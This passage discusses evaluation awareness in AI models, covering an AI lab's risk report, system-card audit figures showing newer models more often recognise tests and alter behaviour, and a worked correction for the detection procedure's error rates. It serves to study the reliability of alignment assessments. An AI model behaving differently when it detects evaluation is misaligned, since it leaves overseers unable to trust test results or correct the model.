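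Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive. It cites experience with earlier models, experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", an examination of the training Anthropic actually used, and the alignment assessment. The second is the closest to evidence from model organisms. It relies on a version of the similarity premise, because it requires an inference from training designed for a test to the training of the models in question. Anthropic is suitably cautious and concludes from this evidence only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

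The system card for Mythos 5.1 includes analyses of the model's internals in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is. One reason to examine the internals is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. The card for its successor, Mythos 5.2, reports how often recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, a figure that cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts had such scores, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

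Cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The meaning of the 43% also depends on how often the procedure is wrong. Suppose it gives a high score to 80% of the transcripts in which awareness affected the model's actions and to 20% of the others. The true share of affected transcripts would then be (0.43 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or about 38%, for Mythos 5.2 and 20% for Opus 5. If it still gave high scores to 80% of the affected transcripts but to 30% of the others, the shares would be 26% and 4%.

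Awareness is more common in the newer model under either pair of invented error rates, so the trend is more certain than the figures. But even the trend depends on the assumption that the procedure has the same error rates on both models. Transcripts in which a model's output includes an explicit statement that it is being tested could help estimate how often the procedure misses real cases, and transcripts of ordinary use could help estimate how often it raises false alarms. Both kinds of transcript would have to come from each new model, since error rates measured on an older one might no longer apply.
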